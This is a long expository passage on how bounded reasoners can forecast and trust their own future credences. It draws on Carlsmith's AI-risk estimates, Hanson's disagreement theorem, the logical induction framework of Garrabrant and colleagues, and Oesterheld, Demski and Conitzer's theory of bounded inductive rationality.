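Unlike a coherent reasoner, a bounded one can easily get into this position by forming each credence separately and never doing the averaging. Carlsmith describes doing this himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, which committed him to expecting that, once such systems existed, he would on average still be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. But when he imagined actually facing them, he expected to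 be much more worried. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If he had expected to be at 20% once the systems existed, and at 0 if nobody built them, his original estimate should have been 13%.

Carlsmith thinks the mistake came from relying on a gut feeling that doesn't respond to distant events. Writing in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, he imagined someone who is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence in catastrophe should now be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while GPT-6 is still far off, she finds it hard to take the "scary smart" case seriously and puts the probability of catastrophe in that case at 20% instead of 50%, so her overall credence is 18%.

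She could lose money this way. Suppose she agrees to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case. When the time comes she will think it is worth $50, and she will have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

She should move to 42% only if she trusts the reaction she foresees. Carlsmith compares this to a person with a phobia of flying, who knows she'll think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane but has no reason to think so now. He is more inclined to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more. The martingale property doesn't determine which of the two credences is more accurate, so he has to judge that separately.

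### Changes of mind one can foresee

Like Anna before her toss, an unbiased reasoner can still foresee which way her credence will probably move. Carlsmith suggests that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they now think is true. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous should then expect to become less worried over time. If she keeps becoming more worried, she has probably made a mistake.

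The suggestion has exceptions, and Carlsmith gives one that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. You are 80% sure that you will see no sign and that your credence will rise to 10%, even though you expect to survive.

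This works only if nothing tells you the size of the waterfall in advance. If you could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, hearing nothing would reassure you just as the missing sign worried you. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI are like the river case. Someone may expect advanced AI to arrive, think it will probably be safe, and expect to learn little about its safety beforehand. She should then expect to become somewhat more worried before she becomes less so. In the boat, though, your credence rises by only two points. If it rose to 50% when the sign didn't appear, then either you had noticed something besides the missing sign, or your earlier credences were wrong.

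Expecting repeated swings is harder to excuse. Suppose a person expects her credence in a claim to go from 20% to 30% and back repeatedly. If she is coherent, the bound on large rises limits the chance of each rise to 20/30, or 2/3. Each fall is a rise from 70% to 80% in her credence that the claim is false, so its chance is at most 70/80, or 7/8. The chance of ten complete swings is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%, so a person who expects her credence to keep alternating with her mood for the rest of the year is not coherent.

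Carlsmith reports moods of this kind. On some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems implausibly specific. Grace's explanation is that a person can hold only part of her evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. For the same problem, Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, recommend that someone who doesn't know which frame of mind is most reliable average the estimates she would make in many of them, instead of relying on her current one. If the person above spends equal time at 20% and 30%, she should settle on 25%.

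A person can remove noise from her opinions by averaging them across moods, but she has to remember or write down what she thought in each mood. Averaging won't help if she overlooks the same objection in every mood.

A bounded reasoner also shouldn't keep an old credence just to have a consistent record. Carlsmith imagines pressing someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says 1 in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later corrects this to 1 in 10⁴⁰. By the earlier bound on large rises, she should have thought there was at most a one in ten billion chance that her credence would ever go so high. Nothing astonishing has happened, but she had never worked out the first number or how it might change. If a bounded reasoner's credences violate the bound, at least one of them was wrong, but she can't tell from the bound which one. Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and adopting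 whatever credence now seems right.

### Theories nobody has thought of

In all these cases, the reasoner could name the credences she might end up with and what would lead her to them. A physicist in 1900 would have a harder time forecasting her credence in Newton's theory of gravity twenty years later. She knows that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than the theory implies. She can consider whether an unseen planet or a cloud of dust is responsible, but she can't assign a credence to general relativity, because Einstein won't complete it until 1915.

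Garber's scientists had a theory but didn't know what it implied, whereas she doesn't have the theory at all. She could reserve some credence, say 0.05, for "a theory nobody has thought of", but that hypothesis gives observations no definite probability, so she can't use it to condition on them.

Her later credences can therefore move a long way without any new observation. Suppose the theories she knows make Mercury's motion only 1% likely. She has left the 0.05 alone, since she couldn't say what an unknown theory would imply about Mercury. Then someone shows her a theory that implies exactly the observed motion. If she gives this theory the whole 0.05 and then takes the motion into account, her credence in it becomes

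0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

A commenter on Kwa's post expects much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe to be of this kind. People can't revise their credences in response to a possibility until something brings it to their attention.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that we can't scientifically predict how our knowledge will grow, and that because this growth strongly influences history, we can't predict the course of history either. He pointed out that if we could say today what we will first learn tomorrow, we would already know it. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a conversation in the Stone Age. One man predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. The other asks what a wheel is, and in explaining it the first man invents the wheel himself.

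The example is convincing about the content of a new idea, but predicting that an idea will come is much easier than predicting what it will be. A mathematician can think it 30% likely that someone will prove the twin prime conjecture within twenty years, without any idea how they would do it. Similarly, the physicist in 1900 could have correctly expected to give up some part of Newton's theory.

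Popper's argument is also about knowledge, but a forecaster may need only credences. Watson could forecast that he would soon be certain of one of two answers without already knowing which was right. Similarly, a scientist who gives a theory some credence today can think that she may accept it next year without already knowing whether it is true.

Popper also applies his conclusion to calculating machines. He holds that no predictor can scientifically predict its own future results until it is too late for the prediction to be useful. This claim is too strong if it covers every feature of a result, because a person or a machine can predict, before adding a long column of even numbers, that the total will be even.

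So Popper doesn't rule out forecasts of later credences, but a reasoner who expects new theories can't derive these forecasts by averaging over a list of possible theories, because she hasn't thought of some of them yet. As a rough guide, she could still look at how often scientists have abandoned theories as well supported as Newton's. How far she should trust this guide, or her own judgement, depends on the average size and direction of her errors.

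### Hanson on average error

Average error is central to a theorem about disagreement by the economist Robin Hanson, which builds on a result Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Aumann considered two coherent people who would have the same credences if they had the same information. He showed that if their estimates of something are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

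Cowen and Hanson illustrate this with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Each knows that the other may have noticed something different, so each treats the other's estimate of the car's age as evidence. They exchange estimates until they agree. At each step, Mary shouldn't be able to tell John whether his next estimate will be higher or lower than the one she has just given, but real people often can. If John says six years and Mary replies three, she can usually predict that his next answer will still be more than three.

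Limited computing power might explain this, since real witnesses can't work out everything their evidence implies. Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, studies people he calls Bayesian wannabes, who would be ideal Bayesians if they had enough time and memory. A wannabe's estimate of any quantity is the estimate an ideal Bayesian would make from her information, plus an error that can depend on the situation in any way.

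A simplified case shows how the theorem works. Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate of the car's age is three years higher than Mary's. Consider all the possible situations in which this would be common knowledge. Averaged over these situations, the ideal estimate from John's information equals the ideal estimate from Mary's, because both equal the average age of the car. The three years must therefore come from their errors:

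John's average error − Mary's average error = 3 years.

John has tried to correct any bias he could find in himself, so he thinks his average error is 0. He must then think that Mary's estimates are on average three years too low. Mary has tried to correct her own biases too, and thinks her average error is 0. So they also disagree about Mary's average error, again by three years.

This second disagreement can't be due to what either of them saw. Mary's average error is taken over all the situations in question, so it is the same number in each of them, and a better view of the car wouldn't help anyone calculate it. Hanson gives the example of two people who value the same gold coin differently because they use different approximations to pi. They agree about the coin's size and the price of gold, and each knows which approximation the other uses. The full theorem also covers people who are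 only nearly certain that they disagree, or who consider themselves only nearly unbiased. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson concludes that disagreements are not fundamentally due to differing information about the world.

The theorem assumes that the two people start with the same credences, and many philosophers think that reasonable people don't have to. It also doesn't help the two people settle the matter, because, as Hanson notes, an average error of this kind would be extremely hard to calculate exactly.

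It doesn't apply directly to one person at two times. John and Mary can talk until each knows what the other thinks, but a mathematician can't find out today what she will think tomorrow, so she and her later self never have common knowledge that they disagree.

The averaging step does carry over, however. Let p be a reasoner's credence today, and let f be the average of her credence tomorrow over all the situations that fit what she now knows. Each credence is the ideal one plus an error. By the martingale property, the ideal credences are equal on average, so

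f − p = average error tomorrow − error today.

The reasoner whose credence is 0.6 today and who expects it to average 0.7 tomorrow can't consistently believe that she is unbiased on both days. She must think that today's credence is too low by 0.1, that tomorrow's will be too high by 0.1 on average, or that errors on both days together account for the difference. Seeing this takes only one subtraction, so it is fair to demand this consistency of a bounded reasoner.

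John and Mary may each have some reason to trust their own judgment over the other's. The reasoner usually has good reason to trust her later self over her present self, because her later self will have the same information and will have thought about it for longer. If she expects flattery or a drug to influence her, she can trust her present self instead. In that case, the average error in her belief tomorrow is the correction that Briggs calls D.

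The equation is less useful in pure mathematics. Every situation in Hanson's model is logically consistent, so the ideal credence in the twin prime conjecture is 1 or 0. The mathematician can't tell how far her credence is from the ideal unless she settles the conjecture. Two people who disagree about the conjecture are already disagreeing about a computation, so Hanson's theorem adds nothing.

She can still estimate her average error over many similar claims. Suppose she gave a credence of 0.6 to each of 50 conjectures that other mathematicians have since settled, and 35 were true. Her credences were too low by 0.1 on average, which is a reason to raise the next one. The reason is not conclusive, because settled conjectures may be unlike the ones that remain open.

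### Patterns too hard to detect

A reasoner with such a record could look for finer patterns in it. Perhaps she is too cautious about conjectures in geometry, or always loses confidence after talking to a particular colleague. Once she notices a pattern, she can allow for it, and it should disappear from her later changes of mind. This suggests that any remaining patterns are ones she can't detect.

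One commenter on Kwa's post tentatively proposes a version of this in terms of computational complexity. Suppose a bounded reasoner can evaluate only programs that run in polynomial time. It will detect any pattern in its beliefs that such a program can describe, and adjust its present credences accordingly. Patterns that require exponential time will persist, because the reasoner cannot consider any hypothesis that describes them.

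The gap between polynomial and exponential time is proven, while the gap between P and NP is only conjectured. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win in chess on boards of unlimited size takes exponential time in general. Suppose a friend with an enormous computer tells the reasoner each week who wins in some position, on ever larger boards. The reasoner's credence that White wins will go to 1 or 0 each time. The rules of chess determine the whole sequence in advance, but no polynomial-time method can predict it in general.

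The proposal seems right to say that a reasoner can remove only the errors it can notice, but P is a poor measure of what it can notice. A reasoner with time for n² steps can't in general run a program that needs n³, though P allows both running times. A pattern can also be easy to compute but very hard to find. Cryptographers use programs that turn a short secret key into a long sequence of zeros and ones. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the next digit, but cryptographers believe that anyone without it can do no better than guess. If they are right and a reasoner's changes of mind followed such a sequence, the reasoner would never detect the pattern, even though it is in P.

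The proposal also misidentifies why she usually can't forecast her own conclusions. She has a minute to make the forecast, while her later self will have had a day to think. If she runs only polynomial-time programs, then so will her later self, and the conclusions she reaches on her own can't follow a pattern that takes exponential time to compute. Such a pattern has to come from outside, as it does from the friend with the computer.

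### Adopting the beliefs one predicts

Suppose she finds a pattern that implies her credence will be 0.93 next week. This prediction may be true only because she acts on it by moving to 0.93 now, as the earlier points about bias seem to recommend. If her rule is always to adopt the credence she predicts, and she knows she will still be following it next week, then predicting 0.93 will make her credence 0.93, just as predicting 0.04 would have made it 0.04. She could come to believe any claim this way, however unreasonable, and still forecast her own credences correctly.

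A little algebra shows what is missing. Let e be the credence that her evidence and arguments support, and suppose she gives her forecast f a weight of w and gives e the rest, so that her credence is

p = wf + (1 − w)e.

If she expects no new evidence and will use the same rule next week, a correct forecast of her credence is p itself. Setting f = p gives (1 − w)p = (1 − w)e. If w is less than 1, p must equal e, so the forecast doesn't affect her final credence. If w is 1, both sides are 0, so any value of p satisfies the equation.

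So a forecast is a reason to change a credence only if it contains something the credence has left out. In ordinary life it often does. If you are about to open a box, and anything you can imagine finding inside would lead you to conclude that your brother packed it, you may as well conclude that now. The forecast depends on what the box might contain and what that would indicate, and neither depends on your plan to adopt the forecast.

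A reasoner can avoid the circle by asking what she would believe after examining the evidence if she had made no forecast. The reasoner at 0.6 did this when she arrived at 0.7. She got the possible values of 0.9 and 0.5 by considering how the argument might turn out, and neither depended on her deciding to move to 0.7.

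## Logical induction and trust in one's future beliefs

The reasoner who moved from 0.6 to 0.7 found and corrected one bias in her credences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that in the long run corrects every bias that a fast program could keep making money from. More precisely, a logical inductor is a sequence of credences over logical sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy with bounded risk can exploit without limit. It isn't logically omniscient, and its credences change as it sees new proofs and thinks for longer, but in the long run it approximately has the martingale property.

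This reasoner is like a mathematician who writes a new page of credences in a notebook every day. Each page records what she already believes, not everything she could work out. She knows at once that 1 + 1 is even, but if the sum is a long row of ones, she has to count them. Until she has counted, she may give the sentence "this sum is even" a credence of 0.5.

### Theorems, prices and traders

A program called the deductive process gives the mathematician a growing list of proven sentences. The list on day n, Dₙ, is finite, and the program never removes a sentence from it. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The mathematician can consult the list, but she should have sensible credences in sentences long before they appear on it.

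Her credences serve as prices, as they do in the Dutch book argument. If her credence today in Goldbach's conjecture is 0.98, she will buy or sell a share for 98 cents that pays $1 if the conjecture is true and nothing if it is false.

Her customers are programs called traders. On day n, a trader places an order after running for a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Suppose her prices are 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", 5 cents for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares in the first, sells three in the second and sells one in the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $0.15 and $0.98, so the order costs $2.47. The four shares it bought are worth $4, and the three it sold in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" are worth nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the trader gains $1.53. If the conjecture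 is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold in it, and gains $0.53.

A trader's order can depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a small enough change in price must make only a small change in the order. For example, a trader can't switch from buying one share to selling one when the price reaches 50 cents, but it can buy less and less as the price rises toward 50 cents and then begin to sell.

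### What counts as exploitation

Suppose the mathematician's price for "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process produces the theorem, the trader risks only what it has spent. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

In the general definition, a trader's cash and shares on day n have a value in each truth-table row that makes every sentence in Dₙ true. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such rows, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

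By this definition, a trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. The deductive process later produces "A or B", but never A or B by itself. At least one of them is true in every remaining row, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The bookie who had computed a digit of pi made money from his customer, but he didn't exploit her in this sense, because one digit yields only a limited profit. She would fail the criterion only if some fast program could keep winning from her forever. She can therefore be ignorant of any particular digit and still meet the criterion, but not if she repeats Carol's mistake every day, since a simple program could sell her the same losing bets each time.

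### How to build a logical inductor

A program can meet this criterion for any deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing such a program from three parts: MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader. If the trader orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares in a sentence when the price is p, it buys two shares at 50 cents and sells one at 80 cents. At 70 cents it doesn't trade, so it can't gain anything. If a trader instead buys one share whatever the price, the price should be $1, because a share is worth at most $1 and nobody can profit by paying that much for it.

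With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so MarketMaker can't set the prices one at a time. Instead, we can adjust a whole list of prices at once, adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, so does this adjustment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit however the sentences turn out.

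A program may not be able to write down the fixed point exactly, so MarketMaker searches lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1.

TradingFirm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the firm works through a list that pairs programs with time limits. It runs each program only up to its limit and skips it that day if it hasn't placed a valid order by then. Every polynomial-time trader is on the list, and on day n the firm uses the first n pairs.

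If the firm just added up the traders' orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited winnings. Budgeter prevents this. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version of the trader whose orders are scaled down so that it can never lose more than $b in any row still possible. The firm gives the version of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the versions' combined losses can never exceed $2.

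Suppose the third trader on the list could exploit the market without ever risking a loss of $4 or more. The firm copies that trader's trades at 1/2⁷, or 1/128, of their size. An unlimited profit divided by 128 is still unlimited, and the other versions can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would also make an unlimited profit. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices against the firm's combined order, so the firm can never gain more than $1. The third trader therefore cannot exploit the market, and the same argument applies to every other trader.

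### Learning ahead of the proofs

The logical induction criterion rules out a reasoner whose credence in a sentence swings between 20% and 30% forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 20 cents and sell it at 30 cents, gaining 10 cents each time without ever owning more than one share. A logical inductor's credence in each sentence must therefore converge to a limit. Similar traders would profit if these limits were incoherent, so the credence in every theorem converges to 1, and the limiting credences in two mutually exclusive claims add up to the limiting credence that one or the other is true.

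A reasoner could also manage much of this for theorems just by giving every sentence a credence of 0 until someone proved it. A logical inductor does better on sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... if some program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Writing a sentence can be much easier than proving it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and φₙ is the claim that it does so on input n. The only way to prove φₙ may be to run the program, which may take until long after day n. The inductor's credence in φₙ on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying shares in these sentences for less than $1 and profit when they were proved.

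Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures, which Ramanujan often stated without proof. After Hardy has verified enough of them, he can believe the next one on the day he hears it.

Sometimes no fast program can find a pattern. If each φₙ is the claim that a particular, extremely remote digit of pi is a 7, and no polynomial-time trader can pick out a group of these digits with more or fewer 7s than usual, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 1/10 as n grows. That credence seemed sensible for a distant digit, even though it is incoherent.

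### Expecting what one will later believe

Sentences of arithmetic can describe any computation, including the one that will produce a later page of the notebook. "My credence in φ on day 200 will be above 0.7" is therefore a sentence with a price of its own. From such prices one can calculate an expected value. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

Eₙ[X] = (1/n) × (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")),

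where Pₙ is the inductor's credence on day n. Suppose that on day 10 it gives equal credence to a later credence of 0.85 and one of 0.25. Three of the ten sentences, up to "X > 0.2", are certain. The next six have credence 1/2 and the last has credence 0, so the expected value is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. The exact average is 0.55. The error comes from cutting the scale into ten steps, and it shrinks as n grows.

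The theorems about later credences use a deferral function f to specify how much later. The function maps each day n to a later day f(n), which must be computable in a number of steps polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) could be n + 1 (tomorrow), 2n or 2ⁿ. The limit on computation ensures that a trader waiting for day f(n) can work out in time that the day has come. It would exclude a rule such as "tomorrow if a certain digit of pi is even, and otherwise the day after" if the digit takes years to compute.

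Write m for f(n), and a ≈ b when the difference between a and b shrinks to 0 as n grows. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call No Expected Net Update is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)].

In words, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n is approximately the credence it then expects to have on day m. This is the martingale property for credences that change through reasoning. It is a special case of a theorem called Expected Future Expectations, which applies to any such sequence of quantities between 0 and 1, for example the proportion of 7s in a stretch of digits:

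Eₙ[Xₙ] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ]].

To get the first theorem from the second, let Xₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

The martingale property by itself didn't rule out Clara, who thought her barometer equally likely to move her credence in rain to 0.8 or 0.2, but rain only 20% likely if it moved to 0.8. A third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, excludes a reasoner who goes on treating mathematical claims in this way. It multiplies both sides by a weight wₘ between 0 and 1, which depends continuously on the prices up to day m:

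Eₙ[Xₙ × wₘ] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[Xₙ] × wₘ].

Let the weight be 1 when the later credence is near 0.8 and 0 when it is near 0.2. Clara's credences make the left side 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the right side 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so they violate the equation by 0.3.

The fourth theorem, Self-Trust, resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle. Choose a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ. Let Iₙ be 0 if the later credence Pₘ(φₙ) is at or below pₙ, let it be 1 if that credence is above pₙ + δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line between them. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

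Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Iₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Iₙ],

where ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to 0. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later credence in φₙ will be above pₙ, its credence in φₙ on that supposition is now at least pₙ. Suppose its credence in φₙ is 0.3, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will later be comfortably above 0.95. It must then have a credence of at least about 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 that this will happen and that φₙ will be true.

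Self-Trust follows from the conditional theorem. If Xₙ is 1(φₙ) and the weight is Iₙ, the left side is approximately equal to the expected value of Pₘ(φₙ) × Iₙ. Pₘ(φₙ) is above pₙ whenever Iₙ is above 0, so this product is never less than pₙ × Iₙ.

Van Fraassen's principle concerns a later credence that equals x exactly. These theorems allow only conditions whose weight varies continuously with the later credence. Concentrating the weight near x gives a version of his principle for later credences close to x. The exact version fails for some sentences that refer to the inductor's own credences. On the other hand, a logical inductor doesn't have to change its credences only by conditioning, as the derivation of reflection for an ideal reasoner required.

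### The trade behind the theorems

Suppose the inductor violates No Expected Net Update by pricing φₙ at 60 cents today while expecting its price on day m to be 70 cents. A trader could buy a share today and sell it on day m. To avoid losing money if the price falls, the trader also sells a contract today, for 70 cents, that pays the day-m price of φₙ. The contract consists of shares in sentences like "the price on day m will be above 0.3".

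| Price on day m | Share bought for 60¢ and sold on day m | Contract sold for 70¢ | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90¢ | +30¢ | −20¢ | 10¢ |
| 60¢ | 0¢ | +10¢ | 10¢ |
| 50¢ | −10¢ | +20¢ | 10¢ |

The trader doesn't need to know anything about φₙ, or whether the later price will be higher or lower. It makes 10 cents because the inductor has given two different prices to things that will be worth the same on day m. (The contract pays the exact price only up to a rounding error, which shrinks as n grows.)

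The trader may appear to be at risk for a while. Before day m, the truth table can still have rows in which φₙ is false and the later price is $1, so the trader would owe 90 cents. After day m, the trader must wait for the deductive process to work out the price on day m. It therefore limits how many of these trades it has open at once. If gaps of 10 cents kept appearing forever, it would make 10 cents from each one it traded on, and its profit would grow without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so gaps of 10 cents must eventually stop. The same is true of gaps of any fixed size, so the difference shrinks to 0.

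The trader needs both of the theorem's conditions. It has to write the order for φₙ on day n, so a fast program must be able to produce the sentence. It also has to recognise day m when it arrives, or it would miss the chance to sell.

The trader can use a similar pair of contracts to profit from someone with Clara's credences. It pays her 10 cents for a contract that will be worth $1 if her later credence is 0.8 and the claim is true. It sells her another for 40 cents, which will pay her later credence in the claim if that credence is 0.8, and nothing if it is 0.2. If she ends up at 0.2, both contracts are worthless. If she ends up at 0.8, the first contract has become an ordinary share in the claim. The trader sells it back to her for 80 cents, which covers what it owes her on the second. The trader keeps 30 cents in either case. Ben's bookie used a similar method, but he profited only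 once, making $1.50.

These trades don't catch every bad forecaster. A reasoner who had a credence of 0.93 in every claim and always predicted 0.93 would satisfy No Expected Net Update perfectly. But she would lose money to other traders, such as one that sold her shares in "1 + 1 = 3" every day. A logical inductor has to avoid exploitation by all the traders at once, so it can't make its forecasts come true just by setting its later credences to match them.

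### What the theorems leave out

None of the four theorems guarantees that the inductor can accurately forecast a particular future credence. If φₙ again states that a remote digit of pi is a 7, and the deductive process has settled it by day m, the inductor's earlier forecast of its day-m credence is about 0.1. Its actual credence on day m will be close to 0 or 1, like the doctor's after her test.

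The theorems also give no guarantee about any particular sentence on any particular day. If a logical inductor's beliefs for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount in that time and exploitation requires unlimited winnings. So even if the mathematician is a logical inductor, she can't use No Expected Net Update to settle whether her present credence in the twin prime conjecture equals her current expectation of her credence in ten years.

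Self-Trust also guarantees less when the inductor thinks its later credence is very unlikely to be above pₙ, because both sides of the inequality are then close to 0. Suppose pₙ is 0.95, the inductor gives its later credence a 1 in 1,000 chance of being above that, and the error on day n is still 0.01. Its current credence in φₙ, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, could then be anything from 0 to 1.

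There is also no general way to tell how long one must wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take a sentence and a tolerance and calculate a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, the inductor's credence stays within that tolerance of 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence. The method would be much the same pair of parallel searches used to show that a computable, coherent reasoner can't be non-dogmatic.

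A logical inductor can take a very long time to learn the cryptographers' sequences, in which anyone with a short key can predict every digit. Some trader has the key written into its code, so the inductor must eventually learn to predict the digits too. But TradingFirm does not use the kth trader on its list until day k. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones and the key is 128 binary digits long, the right trader could come after about 2¹²⁸ others and so go unused for at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ days.

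The commenter who proposed that a reasoner notices exactly the polynomial-time patterns was therefore close to describing a logical inductor, though an inductor may take arbitrarily long to notice them. It also needs far more computing power than the traders it prevents from exploiting it. Budgeter has to value a trader's holdings in every row of the truth table that is still possible, and with 138 logically independent sentences, that means the 2^138 rows of Cherniak's table. MarketMaker then finds its prices by trying one list after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

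*Logical Induction* proves that a computable reasoner can be this good, but it doesn't show how good a reasoner could be on a given computer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this criticism. The theory sets no upper bound on a bounded reasoner's abilities and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires.

The inductor's credences are incoherent at every finite stage. The algorithm explicitly assigns credences to only finitely many sentences at each stage, and every other sentence counts as having credence 0. So some sentences and their negations both have credence 0, although coherence requires the two credences to add up to 1. The inductor's credences approach coherence but never reach it, as must those of any non-dogmatic reasoner that follows a program.

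Recent work confirms that coherent credences are far beyond what a bounded reasoner can calculate. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that credences of 1 in every truth of arithmetic and 0 in every falsehood can't be defined in the language of arithmetic. They find that the most natural weaker requirement allows credences that can be defined but that no program can calculate. The credences that a logical inductor approaches are also definable but not calculable.

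It is also hard to say why an inductor's credence has changed. A price moves because the balance of a huge number of traders has moved, and no step in the process corresponds to recognizing that an argument is strong. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that the mechanism is not very transparent and that someone may yet find a more principled one. Neither paper gives a formula for how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise a mathematician's credence in the twin prime conjecture.

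### Deciding what to do

A program that acts only on what it can prove within a fixed time limit has to treat all unproved statements alike. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to give such a program something like probabilities for these statements. But a logical inductor only forms credences, and doesn't choose which sentences to think about or when to stop thinking and act.

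In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain that logical induction can't be extended to decisions simply by choosing the option with the highest expected reward under the inductor's credences, a point they credit to Garrabrant. An agent that chooses this way may never correct its mistakes about the options it doesn't take. Suppose one door always pays $0.50 and another always pays $0.80, but the agent expects the second to pay $0.20. It never opens the second door, so bets on what it would find there are never settled, and no trader can make money by correcting the mistake. An agent that sometimes chose at random would find out, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require acting at random.

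They begin with decisions instead of credences. Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time it chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also consults a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. For the agent to be rational in their sense, it must meet two requirements:

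- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with pi. On each day t, the agent chooses between receiving the value of the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi and receiving a stated sum x between 0 and 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, which soon becomes impossible. Intuitively, an agent that can't predict the digits should take the sum when x is above 1/2 and the digit when x is below it.

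The two requirements lead to this policy. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises x. It always delivers exactly x, so it never builds up a shortfall, and from some day onwards the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its tests yield 0.5 on average, which is more than it promised, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49 from some day onwards. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the larger of x and 1/2. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average, which requires following the intuitive policy almost all the time.

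Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the digit, promises $0.90 and has $2. Each time it wins, it pays $0.90 and gets back $0.50 on average, so it should run out of money after about five wins.

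A discredited hypothesis can return, because every hypothesis receives a small allowance. On day t, the ith hypothesis might receive 1/(t × i²) dollars. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so the agent never stops giving discredited hypotheses another chance. But the total paid out per day shrinks to 0, and so does the average cost of these experiments. The agent would eventually open the second door because it would test a hypothesis that recommended that door and promised more than $0.50.

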